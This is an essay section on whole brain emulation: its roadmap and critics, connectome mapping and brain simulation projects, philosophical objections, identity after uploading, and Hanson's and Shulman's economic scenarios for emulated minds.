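| 9 | Where those complexes lie inside the cell |
| 10 | The position of single molecules |
| 11 | Quantum interactions |

A model near the top of the table needs little computing power, but building it requires knowing what the brain's regions compute, which is very hard to find out. Near the bottom, the physics is well known, but a model needs an impossible amount of data and computing power.

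An informal poll at the workshop covered little more than a dozen people, most of them already interested in emulation. Most expected level 4, 5 or 6 to be enough, two thought a coarser model might do, and two thought the first emulations might need some elements from levels 8 and 9. For levels 4 to 6, they agreed on a scan with points of 5 × 5 × 50 nanometres, which gives about 1.1 × 10^21 points for a human brain, close to Merkle's figure.

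Sandberg and Bostrom wanted a plan that experiments could show to be wrong, so they set milestones. The first was to deduce what a neuron does from its image, in a case where researchers already knew the answer. The next was to emulate a worm, and after that an insect or snail. If researchers trained the animal before scanning it, they could check whether the emulation had kept what the animal learned. Mice would follow, then larger mammals and finally people.

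The roadmap also separates the technologies by who pays for them. Computers get faster because millions of people buy them. Automatic interpretation of brain scans has few researchers and no mass market, and Sandberg and Bostrom considered such fields the hardest to forecast. Therefore, no one can predict the date of an emulation from the trend in computing power alone, even if that trend continues.

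### The complexity brake

In October 2011, Paul Allen and the computer scientist Mark Greaves published the best-known attack on Kurzweil's plan, *The Singularity Isn't Near*. Allen had co-founded Microsoft and founded a brain research institute in Seattle. Allen and Greaves (2011) allowed that a singularity might happen one day but expected it to take a very long time. They argued that faster computers would not be enough, because someone has to write smarter software.

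AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near*, a summary of the article, lists three ways to get that software. Scientists could understand the brain in detail, duplicate it, or create something equivalent from scratch. Allen and Greaves thought all three were unlikely by 2045, Kurzweil's date for the singularity. Progress in AI has since made their judgement about creating an equivalent from scratch look much the weakest, but the other two routes concern the brain itself.

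They argued that a "complexity brake" would keep scientists from understanding the brain in time. As scientists go deeper into a natural system, they need ever more specialised knowledge and more complicated theories. A computer's memory contains billions of identical transistors, while evolution and experience have shaped each circuit in the brain separately. Understanding the brain's structure is therefore "getting harder as we learn more". The economist Arnold Kling quotes this passage in *The Complexity Brake* and thinks the same is true of cancer and macroeconomics.

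The complexity brake applies most directly to Kurzweil's version of the plan. Against copying, Allen and Greaves argued that a good scan is useless without knowledge of how the parts behave, and that neuroscientists had little of it. Cannon (2011) replied in *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand* that scanning allows people to simulate systems they do not understand. This is true of the system as a whole, as the roadmap proposed, but a simulation still needs rules for how each part behaves, and a scan of a dead cell does not show how the cell worked when it was alive.

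The stomatogastric ganglion, a circuit of about thirty neurons that controls the stomach muscles of crabs and lobsters, illustrates both sides of the dispute. Biologists know all its connections. They still can't fully explain how even some small parts of it work, according to a passage from Matthew Cobb's book *The Idea of the Brain* quoted in *Building brain-inspired AGI is infinitely easier than understanding the brain*. Yet Sandberg and Bostrom named it as one of the few circuits whose models were not far simpler than the circuit itself. Evidently, biologists can build a good model before they have a good explanation, but modeling these thirty neurons took decades of recordings from living cells.

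AI Impacts objected that Allen and Greaves gave no measure of how fast brain science was moving or how far it had to go. Without one, slow progress in the past does not show that scientists will miss a particular date. Kurzweil had the same problem, because he charted the improving resolution of brain scanners but had no way to measure how well anyone understood the brain.

### The argument from the genome

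Kurzweil answered a week later in *Kurzweil responds* (2011), and the blog post *Ray Kurzweil vs. Paul Allen* (2011) quotes his main points. He said he wanted biologically inspired methods that would speed up work on AI, and denied wanting to simulate a whole brain "bottom up" without understanding it. He also called it "simply impossible" for every circuit to be unique, because the brain's design has to fit in the genome.

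The human genome has about three billion letters at two bits each, or some 750 million bytes, and much of it is repetition. Kurzweil estimated in 2010 that compression would reduce it to about 50 million bytes, half of which described the brain, according to Gizmodo's *Ray Kurzweil does not understand the brain*. That leaves 25 million bytes, or about a million lines of code. A list of all the brain's connections would take up far more space, a million times more by Kurzweil's estimate in Edge's *ONE HALF AN ARGUMENT*.

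He concluded that the brain must consist of a few patterns repeated many times. In his account, a module of four types of neuron occurs about ten billion times in the cerebellum, which helps coordinate movement, and a more complicated module occurs about a billion times in the cortex. Learning later adds a great deal of information, but he pointed out that AI systems learn too.

The Gizmodo article reprints a reply by P. Z. Myers, the biologist who had criticised Kurzweil's milestone chart. Myers argued that the genome contains molecular tools and rules for when to use them, not a design for the brain, which takes shape as cells respond to each other and to their surroundings. In *Kurzweil still doesn't understand the brain*, Myers (2010) compared Kurzweil's reasoning to counting a processor's transistors and concluding that all its software must be simple. He agreed that the cortex repeats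 similar elements, but wrote that each of its main neurons is "as unique as a snowflake" and that the differences matter.

Kurzweil never proposed to work out the brain from the genome alone, and Myers accepted this. Their dispute is about what a short genome implies. A short genome limits how much inherited information distinguishes one possible brain from another. But a cell can use the genome's instructions only because it already contains the machinery to carry them out, and a programmer who wanted to follow them would have to model that machinery too. The genome also doesn't record what a person has learned. The argument from the genome's length therefore gives some support to Turing's hope for a simple child machine, which people would then educate, but none to the hope of uploading an adult.

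The worm *C. elegans* is a direct test of whether a small genome makes a nervous system easy to work out. Its genome has about 100 million letters, or 25 million bytes uncompressed, which equals Kurzweil's estimate for the human brain. The worm has only 302 neurons, and biologists published their wiring in 1986, but nobody has emulated its nervous system in the forty years since.

### Blue Brain and the Human Brain Project

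The neuroscientist Henry Markram tried to build a detailed brain model without first scanning a whole brain. In 2005 he started the Blue Brain Project at the Swiss Federal Institute of Technology in Lausanne, using a supercomputer from IBM. The first goal was to model a column of about 10,000 neurons from the cortex of a young rat. In a talk in Oxford in 2009, Markram said that building a human brain was not impossible and that his team could do it in ten years.

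The project's main result appeared in the journal *Cell* in 2015. Markram and more than eighty colleagues had modelled about 31,000 neurons with some 37 million synapses, in a third of a cubic millimetre of rat cortex. They simulated the electrical changes along each neuron's branches, the level of detail that the roadmap's table lists as level 5. No one had mapped the connections in such a piece of tissue, so the team measured samples of each type of neuron, filled a virtual block with digital copies of them, and used rules about where neurons touch to work out where the synapses should be.

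The model reproduced several experimental findings that the team had not used to build it. But it represented an average rat rather than a particular one, it did not learn, and it had no senses or body, so it produced no behaviour to compare with an animal's. Critics asked what it had explained about the brain. Blue Brain ended in 2024 without a model of a whole rat or human brain at this level of detail.

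Markram had meanwhile persuaded the European Union to support a much larger effort, the Human Brain Project. In 2013 the EU chose it as one of its two "flagship" research programmes, with a planned budget of about €1 billion over ten years. Its headline aim was to simulate a human brain. In July 2014 neuroscientists published an open letter criticising the project's narrow focus and the way Markram's team ran it. More than 800 people eventually signed the letter, and a mediation committee largely agreed with them. In 2015 the project's board abolished the three-person executive committee that Markram led, and the new managers shifted the project towards shared tools.

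The Human Brain Project ended in 2023 after spending about €600 million. It had produced a detailed atlas of the human brain, a network of databases and computing services called EBRAINS, two large computers with brain-inspired hardware, and thousands of scientific papers, but not a simulated human brain.

Markram's forecast clearly failed, but this is a weaker test of the roadmap, because neither project scanned a brain and copied it. They had computers and models of neurons but lacked data on how any particular brain is wired, so they had to fill the gaps with averages.

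### Maps of real brains

Neuroscientists now have far more of that data. In 2008, the worm's connectome was the only complete one. In 2024, a consortium published the connectome of an adult female fruit fly's brain, with about 139,000 neurons and 50 million connections, and a map of the male fly's whole central nervous system followed. Zanichelli and colleagues put the cost of mapping at $16,500 per neuron for the first worm and about $100 per neuron for recent work on zebrafish larvae.

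Mammal brains are much harder to reconstruct. In *Reconstructing a brain* (2015), Myers discussed the best effort at the time, by Jeff Lichtman's laboratory at Harvard, and concluded that it was still a very long way from anything that could be called uploading. Lichtman's team had fully reconstructed about 1,500 cubic microns of mouse cortex. Ten years later, a consortium called MICrONS published a reconstruction of a cubic millimetre, more than 600,000 times as much, though people have corrected only part of it. That volume contains about 120,000 neurons and 500 million synapses. The researchers had also recorded the activity of tens of thousands of those neurons while the mouse watched videos.

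In 2024 Harvard and Google published a similar map of a cubic millimetre of human cortex, which surgeons had removed from a woman with epilepsy in order to reach the damaged area beneath. People have fully proofread only 104 of its roughly 16,000 neurons. The sample itself is a tiny part of a brain:

1 mm³ ÷ 1,350,000 mm³ ≈ 0.00007 percent.

Proofreading takes so long because tracing programs often split one neuron into several or merge two into one. According to Schons, a person needs 20 to 30 minutes to correct a fly neuron but can need 40 hours or more for a mouse neuron. At that rate, correcting all 70 million neurons in a mouse brain would take 1.4 million years of full-time work.

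Better software and microscopy are reducing this quickly. PATHFINDER, a program that Google released in 2025, rejects connections that would give a neuron an implausible shape, which cuts human proofreading by a factor of about 80. In expansion microscopy, technicians soak the tissue in a polymer that swells, enlarging the tissue until an ordinary light microscope can show the synapses. E11 Bio, a research non-profit, gives each neuron its own combination of proteins, so that neurons appear in different colours under the microscope and programs mistake one for another less often. *Comparative prospects of imaging methods for whole-brain mammalian connectomics* (2024) treats both electron and expansion microscopy as candidates for mapping whole mammalian brains.

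Schons, a doctor who led the 2025 report, now thinks a mouse connectome is possible in about five years for $100 million. To map a human brain for a billion dollars, the cost would have to fall to about one cent per neuron. The cost per neuron took nearly forty years to fall from $16,500 to $100, halving about every five years. At that pace, it would take almost seventy more years to reach one cent. Schons expects automation to speed this up, but he still estimates that the first human connectome will cost around $100 billion.

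### Recording a brain at work

Researchers have to record from a living brain to learn when and how often its neurons fire, and they are much further behind with this. No one has recorded every pulse from more than 90 percent of any animal's neurons at once.

Researchers have come closest to recording a whole brain's activity in larval zebrafish. They make the neurons glow when calcium flows in and can film almost the whole brain, but the glow changes too slowly to show single pulses. Even in the worm, the best recordings cover only about half of the neurons while the animal is held still. They cover less than a third while it crawls, because its head swings too fast for current programs to follow.

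The numbers for mammals show the size of the gap. Schons assumes that each neuron needs 200 measurements a second. The best optical methods record about a million neurons 20 times a second:

- achieved so far: 1 million × 20 = 20 million measurements a second;
- mouse brain: 70 million × 200 = 14 billion;
- human brain: 86 billion × 200 = 17 trillion.

Recording would have to improve 700-fold for a mouse and more than 800,000-fold for a person. More equipment alone will not solve the problem, because light penetrates only a short way into brain tissue and electrodes damage the tissue they pass through. Zanichelli and colleagues expect maps of large brains to arrive long before complete recordings of them. Modellers would then have to infer what a neuron does from its shape and chemistry. Merkle hoped to do this in 1989, but nobody can yet do it reliably.

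### Running the maps

Philip Shiu and colleagues published a model of the fruit fly's brain in *Nature* in 2024 that is the best test of how much wiring alone can explain. They built it from the connectome, using the same simple equation for every neuron and distinguishing only between excitatory and inhibitory connections. When they activated the model's sugar-tasting neurons, activity spread to the neurons that extend the fly's mouthparts. The model also predicted which neurons take part in feeding and in grooming the antennae, and experiments on living flies confirmed most of the predictions.

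This is strong evidence that the wiring matters more than the details of individual cells for some simple reflexes. But Schons points out that most of the virtual brain was silent during these tests. The model did not fly, court a mate or learn anything.

In March 2026 Eon Systems, a company that Shiu had joined, connected this model to an existing simulation of a fly's body and released a video of the virtual fly walking, grooming itself and feeding. The brain model supplied a few commands, such as when to walk and which way to turn. Separate control programs worked out how the legs should move, and the lifelike walk came mainly from them. In a real fly the nerve cord controls much of the leg movement, but the connectome behind the model did not include it. The newer male connectome, which programmers used to build the video-game demonstrations of September 2026, does include the nerve cord.

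Other groups have put size first. In 2024, researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai simulated 86 billion neurons, as many as a human brain has, on 14,000 graphics processors. Simulating five minutes of brain activity took ten hours. They estimated the wiring from an MRI scan of one of the researchers, but MRI cannot show single cells. They also gave each neuron about 600 synapses, a tenth to a fifth of the real number. The simulation therefore has almost none of a particular brain's structure.

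In November 2025 a team from Japan and the Allen Institute in Seattle used the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku to simulate the whole cortex of a mouse, with nearly ten million neurons and 26 billion synapses. They modelled the electrical changes within each neuron, as Blue Brain had done for a far smaller piece of tissue. Fugaku took about half a minute to simulate each second of activity. If the work grows in proportion to the number of neurons, it would simulate a human brain at this level of detail about 275,000 times slower than real time. The team based the wiring on the institute's databases of cell types and connections, so this model too represents a typical mouse. The simulation showed that the computing is feasible for a small mammal, but did not test whether the simulated cortex works like a real one.

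### Which details matter

In 2025 Ariel Zeleznikow-Johnston and two colleagues published *What are memories made of?*, a survey of 312 neuroscientists. About 70 percent agreed that the brain maintains long-term memories mainly through the pattern of its connections and the strength of its synapses. They disagreed about which features of a synapse matter and how fine a scan would have to be to capture them. Their median estimate of the chance that a preserved brain contains enough information for an emulation was about 40 percent.

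The survey also asked when the first emulations would appear.

| Emulation | Surveyed neuroscientists (median) | Schons |
|---|---|---|
| Worm | 2045 | no date given |
| Fruit fly or young fish | not asked | 2029 to 2034 |
| Mouse | 2065 | 2030s |
| Human | 2125 | late 2040s |

Schons allows for a delay of ten years for the mouse and 20 to 50 years for the human, and his dates depend on a large rise in spending. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people in the world work directly on brain emulation. Schons expects the first human emulation to combine data from many people, so it would not be an upload of any one person. AI already does much of the tracing, but he doubts that it will speed up the whole process as much, because computers cannot shorten the time it takes to prepare and slice tissue.

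All of these dates depend on what an emulation has to include, which no one yet knows. Besides neurons and synapses, the brain has glial cells, which support neurons and affect their signals, and gap junctions, which let current pass directly from one cell to the next. Chemicals such as hormones and neuropeptides change how whole groups of neurons respond, and most current models leave them out. According to *Superintelligence Reading Group 3*, the physicist Richard Jones argues that a model would have to go down to the level of molecules, which would make emulation infeasible. Shiu's fly model suggests that far less detail is enough for a feeding reflex, but a reflex needs no memory, and the chemistry may matter most for learning and changes of mood.

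Zanichelli and colleagues propose to settle the question in small animals by collecting data on the activity, wiring and chemistry of the same individual, then testing which details a model needs to match that animal. Researchers from Harvard, Google and the Janelia research campus in Virginia have come closest to doing this. They recorded about 70,000 neurons in one larval zebrafish as it responded to moving patterns, then scanned the same fish's brain with an electron microscope. If a model built from that wiring predicts the recorded activity well, level 4 may be enough for a fish. If it does not, the missing information may lie in molecules that an electron microscope hardly shows.

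## What would follow if a brain ran on a computer

A working emulation of a human brain would not by itself be a singularity. In *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) examined how far emulation would lead to one. He restated Good's intelligence explosion as three claims: there will be human-level AI, AI more intelligent than any person will soon follow, and superintelligence will come soon after that. By superintelligence he meant AI at least as far above the cleverest human as that human is above a mouse. His first argument for human-level AI was based on brain emulation.

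### The emulation argument

The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The human brain is a machine.
2. People will be able to emulate this machine before long.
3. If they emulate it, there will be AI.
4. So, unless something prevents it, there will be AI before long.

Chalmers uses "machine" to mean a system of parts that obey laws and affect each other in lawful ways. Other organs appear to be machines in this sense, and he sees little evidence that the brain is an exception. He uses "before long" to mean within centuries, and "defeaters" to mean things that could prevent AI, such as wars, bans and a lack of interest. The third premise is close to true by definition because he measures intelligence by behaviour alone, so an emulation that behaves roughly as a person does counts as AI.

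The argument therefore depends mostly on the second premise. Chalmers supports it partly by pointing out that a computer can simulate physical processes as closely as anyone likes. This shows at most that emulation is possible, not when it might be achieved. Simulating every molecule in a brain is far beyond any existing computer, so emulating one "before long" depends on finding a much coarser level of description that still works.

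Chalmers also gave an argument for human-level AI that does not depend on emulation. Evolution produced human intelligence without any foresight, so people, who have foresight, should be able to produce it much faster. If emulation proved impossible, his case for a singularity could still rest on this argument.

### Objections from computability

The Oxford philosopher J. R. Lucas rejected the first premise in 1961. He relied on Kurt Gödel's theorem that any consistent set of rules rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statement unprovable. Lucas argued that a machine following the rules cannot prove the statement but a person can see that it is true, so no mind is a machine. But a person can be sure that the statement is true only by knowing that the rules are consistent, meaning that they never contradict each other, and nobody could check that for the enormous set of rules that would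 describe a brain. Turing had already remarked in 1950 that nobody had proved people to be free of such limits.

The mathematical physicist Roger Penrose accepts that the brain obeys physical laws, but thinks no computer can simulate all of them. Some mathematical questions have definite answers that no single program can always find, such as whether a given program will ever stop running. If the physics behind conscious thought also cannot be computed, a computer could not reproduce even the brain's outward behaviour. Penrose argued for this in his 1989 book *The Emperor's New Mind*, and a year later repeated the argument against Moravec's *Mind Children* in a review for The New York Review of Books. He looked for the missing physics in a future theory of quantum gravity, but few physicists or neuroscientists have agreed with him. In 2000 the physicist Max Tegmark calculated that delicate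 quantum states in a warm brain would last less than a trillionth of a second, while neurons take about a thousandth of a second to fire.

In *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), a critique of the AI of his day, the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued that people do not think by following rules. They rely on skill and a sense of what matters, which they get from having a body and growing up among other people. This was a good criticism of programs that reasoned with explicit rules. But an emulation would contain rules for how cells behave, not rules of thought, and an emulated chess master would have the skill in the same form as the original. Chalmers notes that Dreyfus accepted that the brain could be a mechanism of this kind. Dreyfus's point about the body still applies, which is one reason the 2008 roadmap included a simulated body.

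Miguel Nicolelis, a neuroscientist known for connecting monkeys' brains to robot arms, said in 2013 that the brain is not computable because its most important features come from unpredictable, nonlinear interactions among billions of cells. But computers routinely simulate weather, which is also nonlinear and unpredictable. They cannot predict which day it will rain next month, but they can produce weather that might have happened, and Sandberg and Bostrom ask no more of an emulation. In a 2015 book with the mathematician Ronald Cicurel, Nicolelis added that neurons together create electromagnetic fields whose continuous values a digital machine cannot capture exactly. But a computer can approximate a field, so this matters only if errors smaller than the brain's own noise would change what the brain can do, which he has not shown. If the fields do matter, modelling them could still greatly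 increase the computing power an emulation needs.

Chalmers's general reply to Lucas, Penrose and Dreyfus is that AI does not have to be a conventional computer program. If brains exploit some exotic physical process, engineers could build devices that exploit it too. This saves his conclusion, but nearly everything that Moravec, Hanson and Shulman predicted about emulations depends on the mind being a program that people can store, copy and run faster. Quantum mechanics forbids making an exact copy of an unknown quantum state, so if Penrose were right, engineers might be able to build an artificial brain and still be unable to copy the mind in it.

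### Behaviour without a mind

John Searle, a philosopher at Berkeley, did not dispute the first two premises. In 1980 he imagined a man who knows no Chinese sitting in a room with a rulebook for manipulating Chinese characters. People pass in questions in Chinese, and the man follows the rules to pass out perfect answers without understanding any of it. Searle concluded that running a program is not enough for understanding. He also considered a program that simulates every neuron in a Chinese speaker's brain. He answered that if the man operated water pipes and valves arranged like those neurons, neither the man nor the pipes would understand Chinese. Searle thought a simulated mind would not be a real mind, just as a simulated storm does not get anyone wet.

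Chalmers agrees that a simulated storm is not a storm, but points out that a simulated computer is a computer. Some properties depend on what a thing is made of and others only on how its parts affect each other, and a good simulation preserves the second kind. Searle's examples do not show which kind of property consciousness is. They rely on the feeling that pipes could not understand anything, but it is just as hard to see how neurons could.

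In a related thought experiment, the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that looks up each of its replies in an enormous table. Such a machine could hold a conversation without thinking, which is a good reason not to judge a mind by behaviour alone. But the example has little bearing on emulations, because they reproduce the brain's inner steps as well as its output.

These critics make very different predictions about what an emulation would do.

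| Critic | Premise rejected | Would it behave like a person? | Would it be conscious? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lucas | The brain is a machine | No | No |
| Penrose | People will be able to emulate it | No | No |
| Dreyfus | People will be able to emulate it | Not by following rules of thought | Not his main concern |
| Nicolelis | People will be able to emulate it | No | No |
| Searle | An emulation would be AI | Yes, in principle | No |

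If Searle is right, emulations would not be conscious, but they could still do every job that people do. Penrose complained that Moravec had ignored this possibility, which would make his future dismal. People would hand over their authority, and in Moravec's version their bodies too, and consciousness would be "ruled by insentient robots". Searle's objection therefore isn't evidence against a singularity, but it does give people a reason to care how one turns out.

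### Why a better copy is not a cleverer one

For Chalmers, emulating a brain would not be enough to show that AI can become more intelligent than any person. His argument for that step relies on an "extendible method", one that people can easily improve to produce more intelligent systems. Programmers can usually improve a program, and researchers who build an AI by machine learning can improve the learning algorithm or let it learn for longer. Having children produces human-level intelligence but is not extendible in this way, since, as Chalmers points out, better sex would not necessarily produce genius babies.

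Emulation has the same defect, because correcting the errors in an emulation improves it only until it matches the original brain. A perfect emulation of an average person would have only average abilities. The emulation argument therefore supports the first of Chalmers's three claims but not the second.

He thought emulations might still help. They could run on faster hardware or work in large groups, and researchers could study and modify them far more easily than living brains. Any of these might lead to an extendible method, but each requires a further discovery about how to make a mind more intelligent. He also saw an advantage in starting from people, because emulations would probably share the basic values of the humans they came from.

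By Vinge's definition, a crowd of fast minds with ordinary intelligence would not be a singularity, but Moravec and Hanson thought it could still change the world completely.

### Moravec's operation

In the last part of the 1978 version of his essay on the PDP-10, Moravec described how a person might move into a computer. He expected robots to outclass people whether or not anyone did this. The operation was optional, "for the egomaniacs among us", who would want to keep up.

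The patient lies awake in an operating theatre, with the skull under local anaesthetic, next to a powerful computer that has no program to run. A surgeon, probably a machine, measures the structure and chemistry of about 100 neurons clumped near the surface of the brain, without damaging them. The surgeon writes a program that simulates the clump and runs fine wires from the computer to the clump's edges, so that the program receives the same signals as the cells. When the program's output matches theirs, the surgeon installs tiny relays that can switch the rest of the brain from the real clump to the simulated one. The patient switches between the two by pressing and releasing a button a few times. If nothing feels different, the surgeon makes the connection to the simulation permanent and removes the neurons.

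The surgeon then moves on to the next clump and continues until the skull is empty. Moravec's figure of 40 billion neurons gives 400 million clumps. At one clump per second, the operation would take almost thirteen years, so the surgeon would have to replace many at once.

Afterwards the patient, who never lost consciousness, finds a control labelled "speed". It has been on "slow" to keep the simulation in step with the remaining brain tissue. Turned to "fast", it lets the patient think a thousand times faster than before:

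8,766 hours in a year ÷ 1,000 ≈ 8.8 hours.

A simulated brain running a thousand times faster than a biological one would do a year's thinking in a working day. An hour's conversation with a biological person would feel six weeks long, and a signal sent by optical cable from London to Sydney and back would seem to take about three minutes.

Moravec considered speed only "a minor first step". Once a person's mind ran as a program, a computer could copy it, store it in case of accidents or send it to the Moon by radio. Two copies that had lived apart could merge their memories. People could also take on each other's memories and skills. Moravec thought the temptation to replace one's own talents with better ones would slowly wear away individuality, until everyone belonged to a single community mind.

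Penrose doubted that the button would prove anything. Many parts of the cortex do such subtle work that a patient might not notice when a small part stopped. As more of the brain disappeared, less of the person would be left to notice, and awareness could fade while the computer carried on.

Chalmers used the same operation to argue the opposite. He supposed that each replacement does exactly what the original neurons did, so that the patient's behaviour never changes. If consciousness vanished suddenly at some point, replacing a single neuron would make the difference between a full mental life and none. If it faded gradually, the patient would at some stage have lost half their experience while sincerely insisting that nothing had changed. He found both possibilities so hard to believe that he concluded consciousness most probably stays throughout.

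Some people are badly wrong about their own experience. In a rare condition called Anton syndrome, patients who have gone blind through brain damage insist that they can see. But they walk into furniture and describe things that aren't there, so something in their thinking has failed. Chalmers's patient would have no such failure. Penrose could reply that a computer would not behave exactly like the missing neurons, but then the dispute is about computability again, and experiments on much smaller pieces of tissue could help settle it.

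### Whether the patient survives

A conscious upload might still be a different person from the original. Chalmers gives an argument on each side, both about a man called Dave.

Suppose a scanner copies Dave's brain into a computer and leaves the brain unharmed. The one with the body seems to be Dave, who keeps his house and his friends, and the one in the computer seems to be a copy. If the copy is not Dave while the body lives, it is hard to see why destroying the body would turn the copy into him. If this argument is right, a scan that destroys the brain kills the patient.

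Suppose instead that surgeons replace one percent of Dave's brain with artificial parts each month for 100 months. No single operation seems enough to kill him, so the fully artificial Dave at the end should still be Dave. If he survives when the replacement takes years, he should also survive when it takes hours or seconds, or happens all at once.

The two arguments can't both be right. Chalmers leans towards survival, but he is fairly confident only about gradual uploading and would hesitate to have his brain destroyed in a single step. Philosophers are also divided. In a 2009 survey of 931 philosophers, 38 percent accepted or leaned towards the view that someone survives a teletransporter, which destroys the body and rebuilds it elsewhere from new matter, and 31 percent thought that the person dies. The 2020 edition of the survey included a question about uploading itself, and about 54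 percent chose death and 27 percent survival.

The answer is crucial for anyone who hopes to live forever by uploading, but it matters much less for the economy, because the economic effects would require only a few willing volunteers.

### What copying does to wages

Robin Hanson, the economist who had questioned Moravec's evidence about computer power, worked out what might follow from those few volunteers. In *If Uploads Come First*, Hanson (1994) assumed that designing AI from scratch would stay very hard, while scanning and models of small brain parts would improve. People could then move a mind to a computer without understanding how it works, as programmers do when they move old software to a new machine.

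His example is an uploaded contract lawyer. Someone offers to pay for a copy of her, which would have to find its own work. She might agree if the copy could earn enough to make its life worth living. The copy could even borrow the price of its own computer and pay the loan back from its wages. Let m be the lowest income on which a copy would choose to live, K the price of a new brain and body, and r the yearly interest rate. Another copy is worth making as long as the yearly wage w is greater than

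m + rK.

Each new copy of a simulated lawyer competes with the other lawyers and pushes their wages down. The copying stops only when the wage has fallen to a copy's living costs plus the interest on its hardware. In an invented example, if a copy can live on $5,000 a year and its hardware costs $100,000 at 10 percent annual interest, lawyers' wages fall to $15,000 a year. They fall further when hardware gets cheaper.

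Even if most uploads refused to be copied, a few who agreed would be enough to fill the market. A profession would soon consist largely of copies of whoever was good at the job and willing to live on the least, and lenders would look for such people. Hanson concluded that natural selection would again shape human values, because those who thought a hard life worth living would multiply. The change would also affect workers with bodies, although he expected cleaners to keep their jobs longer than programmers.

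Hanson did not regard this as a disaster, because total wealth would rise and people who owned land or shares could stop working and still get richer. Governments could tax uploads and compensate those who owned nothing but their ability to work. He admitted that political systems often fail to reach such bargains.

He assumed that the hardware would be cheap by then. In 1994 he used 10^15 instructions per second as the speed needed to run one brain at normal speed. The table combines that figure and two of Sandberg and Bostrom's with the price of the 2025 graphics card, $999. It treats an instruction as equal to a floating-point operation and includes only the cost of the chips.

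| What one emulation needs | Operations per second | Cost of chips |
|---|---|---|
| Hanson's 1994 figure | 10^15 | $18,000 |
| Neurons that exchange pulses | 10^18 | $18 million |
| Electrical changes within neurons | 10^22 | $180 billion |

A copy that runs on $18,000 of chips could undercut almost any professional, but one that needs $18 million of chips could undercut very few. Running a copy a thousand times faster would cost about a thousand times as much. If computing power per dollar keeps doubling every 21 months, as it has on average since 2000, the price of the chips would take about seventeen years to fall from $18 million to $18,000. How suddenly wages would fall therefore depends on which technology arrives last. If scanning or the models of neurons arrive last, computers will already be cheap and the change will be abrupt. If the hardware arrives last, the first copies will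 be too expensive for most work and everyone will have years of warning.

Hanson developed the scenario in his 2016 book *The Age of Em* ("em" is his word for an emulation). He imagined cities of ems, most of them copies of fewer than a thousand people. They would typically think roughly a thousand times faster than humans do. In a talk on the book, he explained why he did not expect ordinary AI to come first. He had asked researchers with at least twenty years in the field how far it had advanced toward human-level ability in that time, and they usually said 5 to 10 percent of the way. At that rate, getting all the way there would take two to four centuries. Progress in AI since then has undermined that estimate.

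Bryan Caplan, an economist and colleague of Hanson's, granted the technology for the sake of argument but objected in Econlib (2016) that the reasoning from it "simply isn't very rigorous".

### Copies that agree to be deleted

In Hanson's scenario, each copy looks after its own interests. In *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, Shulman (2010) considered groups of related emulations whose members are ready to sacrifice themselves for the group's shared aims. He called these groups superorganisms and argued that they would outcompete everyone else.

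People work much better when they are rested and interested. An employer could save the state of an emulation at its best moment, start a copy from it for each short task and delete the copy when the task is done. A mind at its peak would then do every hour of work. Shulman thought this might multiply output several times. A group could also try different ways of teaching on thousands or millions of copies, keep the best pupils and delete the rest. Most people would refuse to live like this, but someone who regards a copy made last night as the same person might see deletion as no worse than forgetting an evening. Once competition has driven wages down to the cost of hardware, even a modest advantage lets one group outbid the others for the computers they all need to stay alive.

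The same loyalty has political uses. A government could staff its army and police with copies of one trusted person and regularly replace them with fresh copies of the saved original, before their views drifted. Shulman saw that this could uphold a liberal constitution or make a dictatorship permanent. Rival states might use mixed teams of copies to check that both sides were keeping a treaty. He also warned that a superorganism could accept losing 90 percent of its own population in a surprise attack that would destroy the enemy, because it could treat the loss as routine and make new copies. Self-interested individuals would recoil from such an attack.

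Hanson replied in a blog post, *Shulman On Superorgs*, that shared values are harder to maintain than they look. Families and small teams manage to share values, but nations do so much less. Copies that do different jobs learn different things, and there may be no way to merge what they have learned into one mind. A group that keeps returning to a single saved original would therefore lose much of its ability to innovate. He thought contracts and property rights could secure most of the same benefits, since an emulation can agree before it is copied that the copy will end when it can no longer earn enough to support itself.

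Hanson's point about learning is the hardest for Shulman to answer, because deleting a copy to keep it loyal also erases its experience. Shulman did allow for saving a new state after a period of training, but the copy's values could drift each time. Superorganisms look most plausible for short, standard tasks and least plausible for research, the work that matters most for a singularity.

### A fourth phase of growth

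Hanson also argued that emulations would make the economy grow much faster. In IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity* (2008), he divided human history into three phases, each with a roughly steady growth rate.

| Phase | Doubling time | Speed-up over the phase before |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting and gathering | about 250,000 years | |
| Farming | about 900 years | about 250 times |
| Industry | about 15 years | 60 times |

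He measured the first two phases mainly by population and the third by economic output. If another change of the same kind came, growth would speed up by a factor of between 60 and 250. He wrote that the economy would then double in somewhere between a week and a month, but his own factors give a slightly slower pace:

15 years ÷ 250 ≈ 22 days, and 15 years ÷ 60 ≈ 3 months.

An invention could cause such a jump only if it affected almost the whole economy. Farming, energy and transport are each too small a part of a rich economy, but wages make up about two-thirds of income, so Hanson looked for something that could replace human labour. Emulations could do this, and they would speed up growth for three reasons. Factories can make a computer much faster than parents and schools can produce a worker. The cost of computing falls faster than the economy grows, so the cost of workers would start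 to fall that fast too. And a faster-growing economy would spend more on improving computers. This argument does not require any machine to be more intelligent than a person.

Nordhaus's model of growth depends on machines being able to replace workers easily, a condition that emulations also meet. Ordinary machines replace people in some tasks and make them more valuable in others, but an emulation could by definition do any mental work that the person it was copied from could do.

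The historical pattern provides much weaker support because it contains only two jumps. Even if the next jump comes from the same distribution as those two, it is equally likely to be the smallest, the middle or the largest of the three, so it has only a one in three chance of falling between 60 and 250.

The forecast also depends heavily on the choice of equation. In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, Hanson (1998, revised 2000) fitted two models to estimates of world output since two million BC. The simpler one adds several exponential curves together. The other combines an old way of living x and a new one y as

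(x^a + y^a)^(1/a),

where a small value of a makes the change from one to the other gradual and a large value makes it sharp. The two fit almost equally well, with average errors of 1.8 and 1.7 percent. Yet the first gives possible doubling times for the next phase of between 0.05 and 4 years, while the second, which Hanson preferred, gives 1.3 to 2.3 weeks.

World economic growth has since been slower than the preferred model predicted. In the model, growth in the industrial phase speeds up towards a doubling time of 6.3 years and reaches the halfway point of that change in 2020, when the economy should have been doubling about every twelve or thirteen years. In the decade before the pandemic, world output grew by 3 to 3.5 percent a year, a rate that doubles output every 20 to 23 years.

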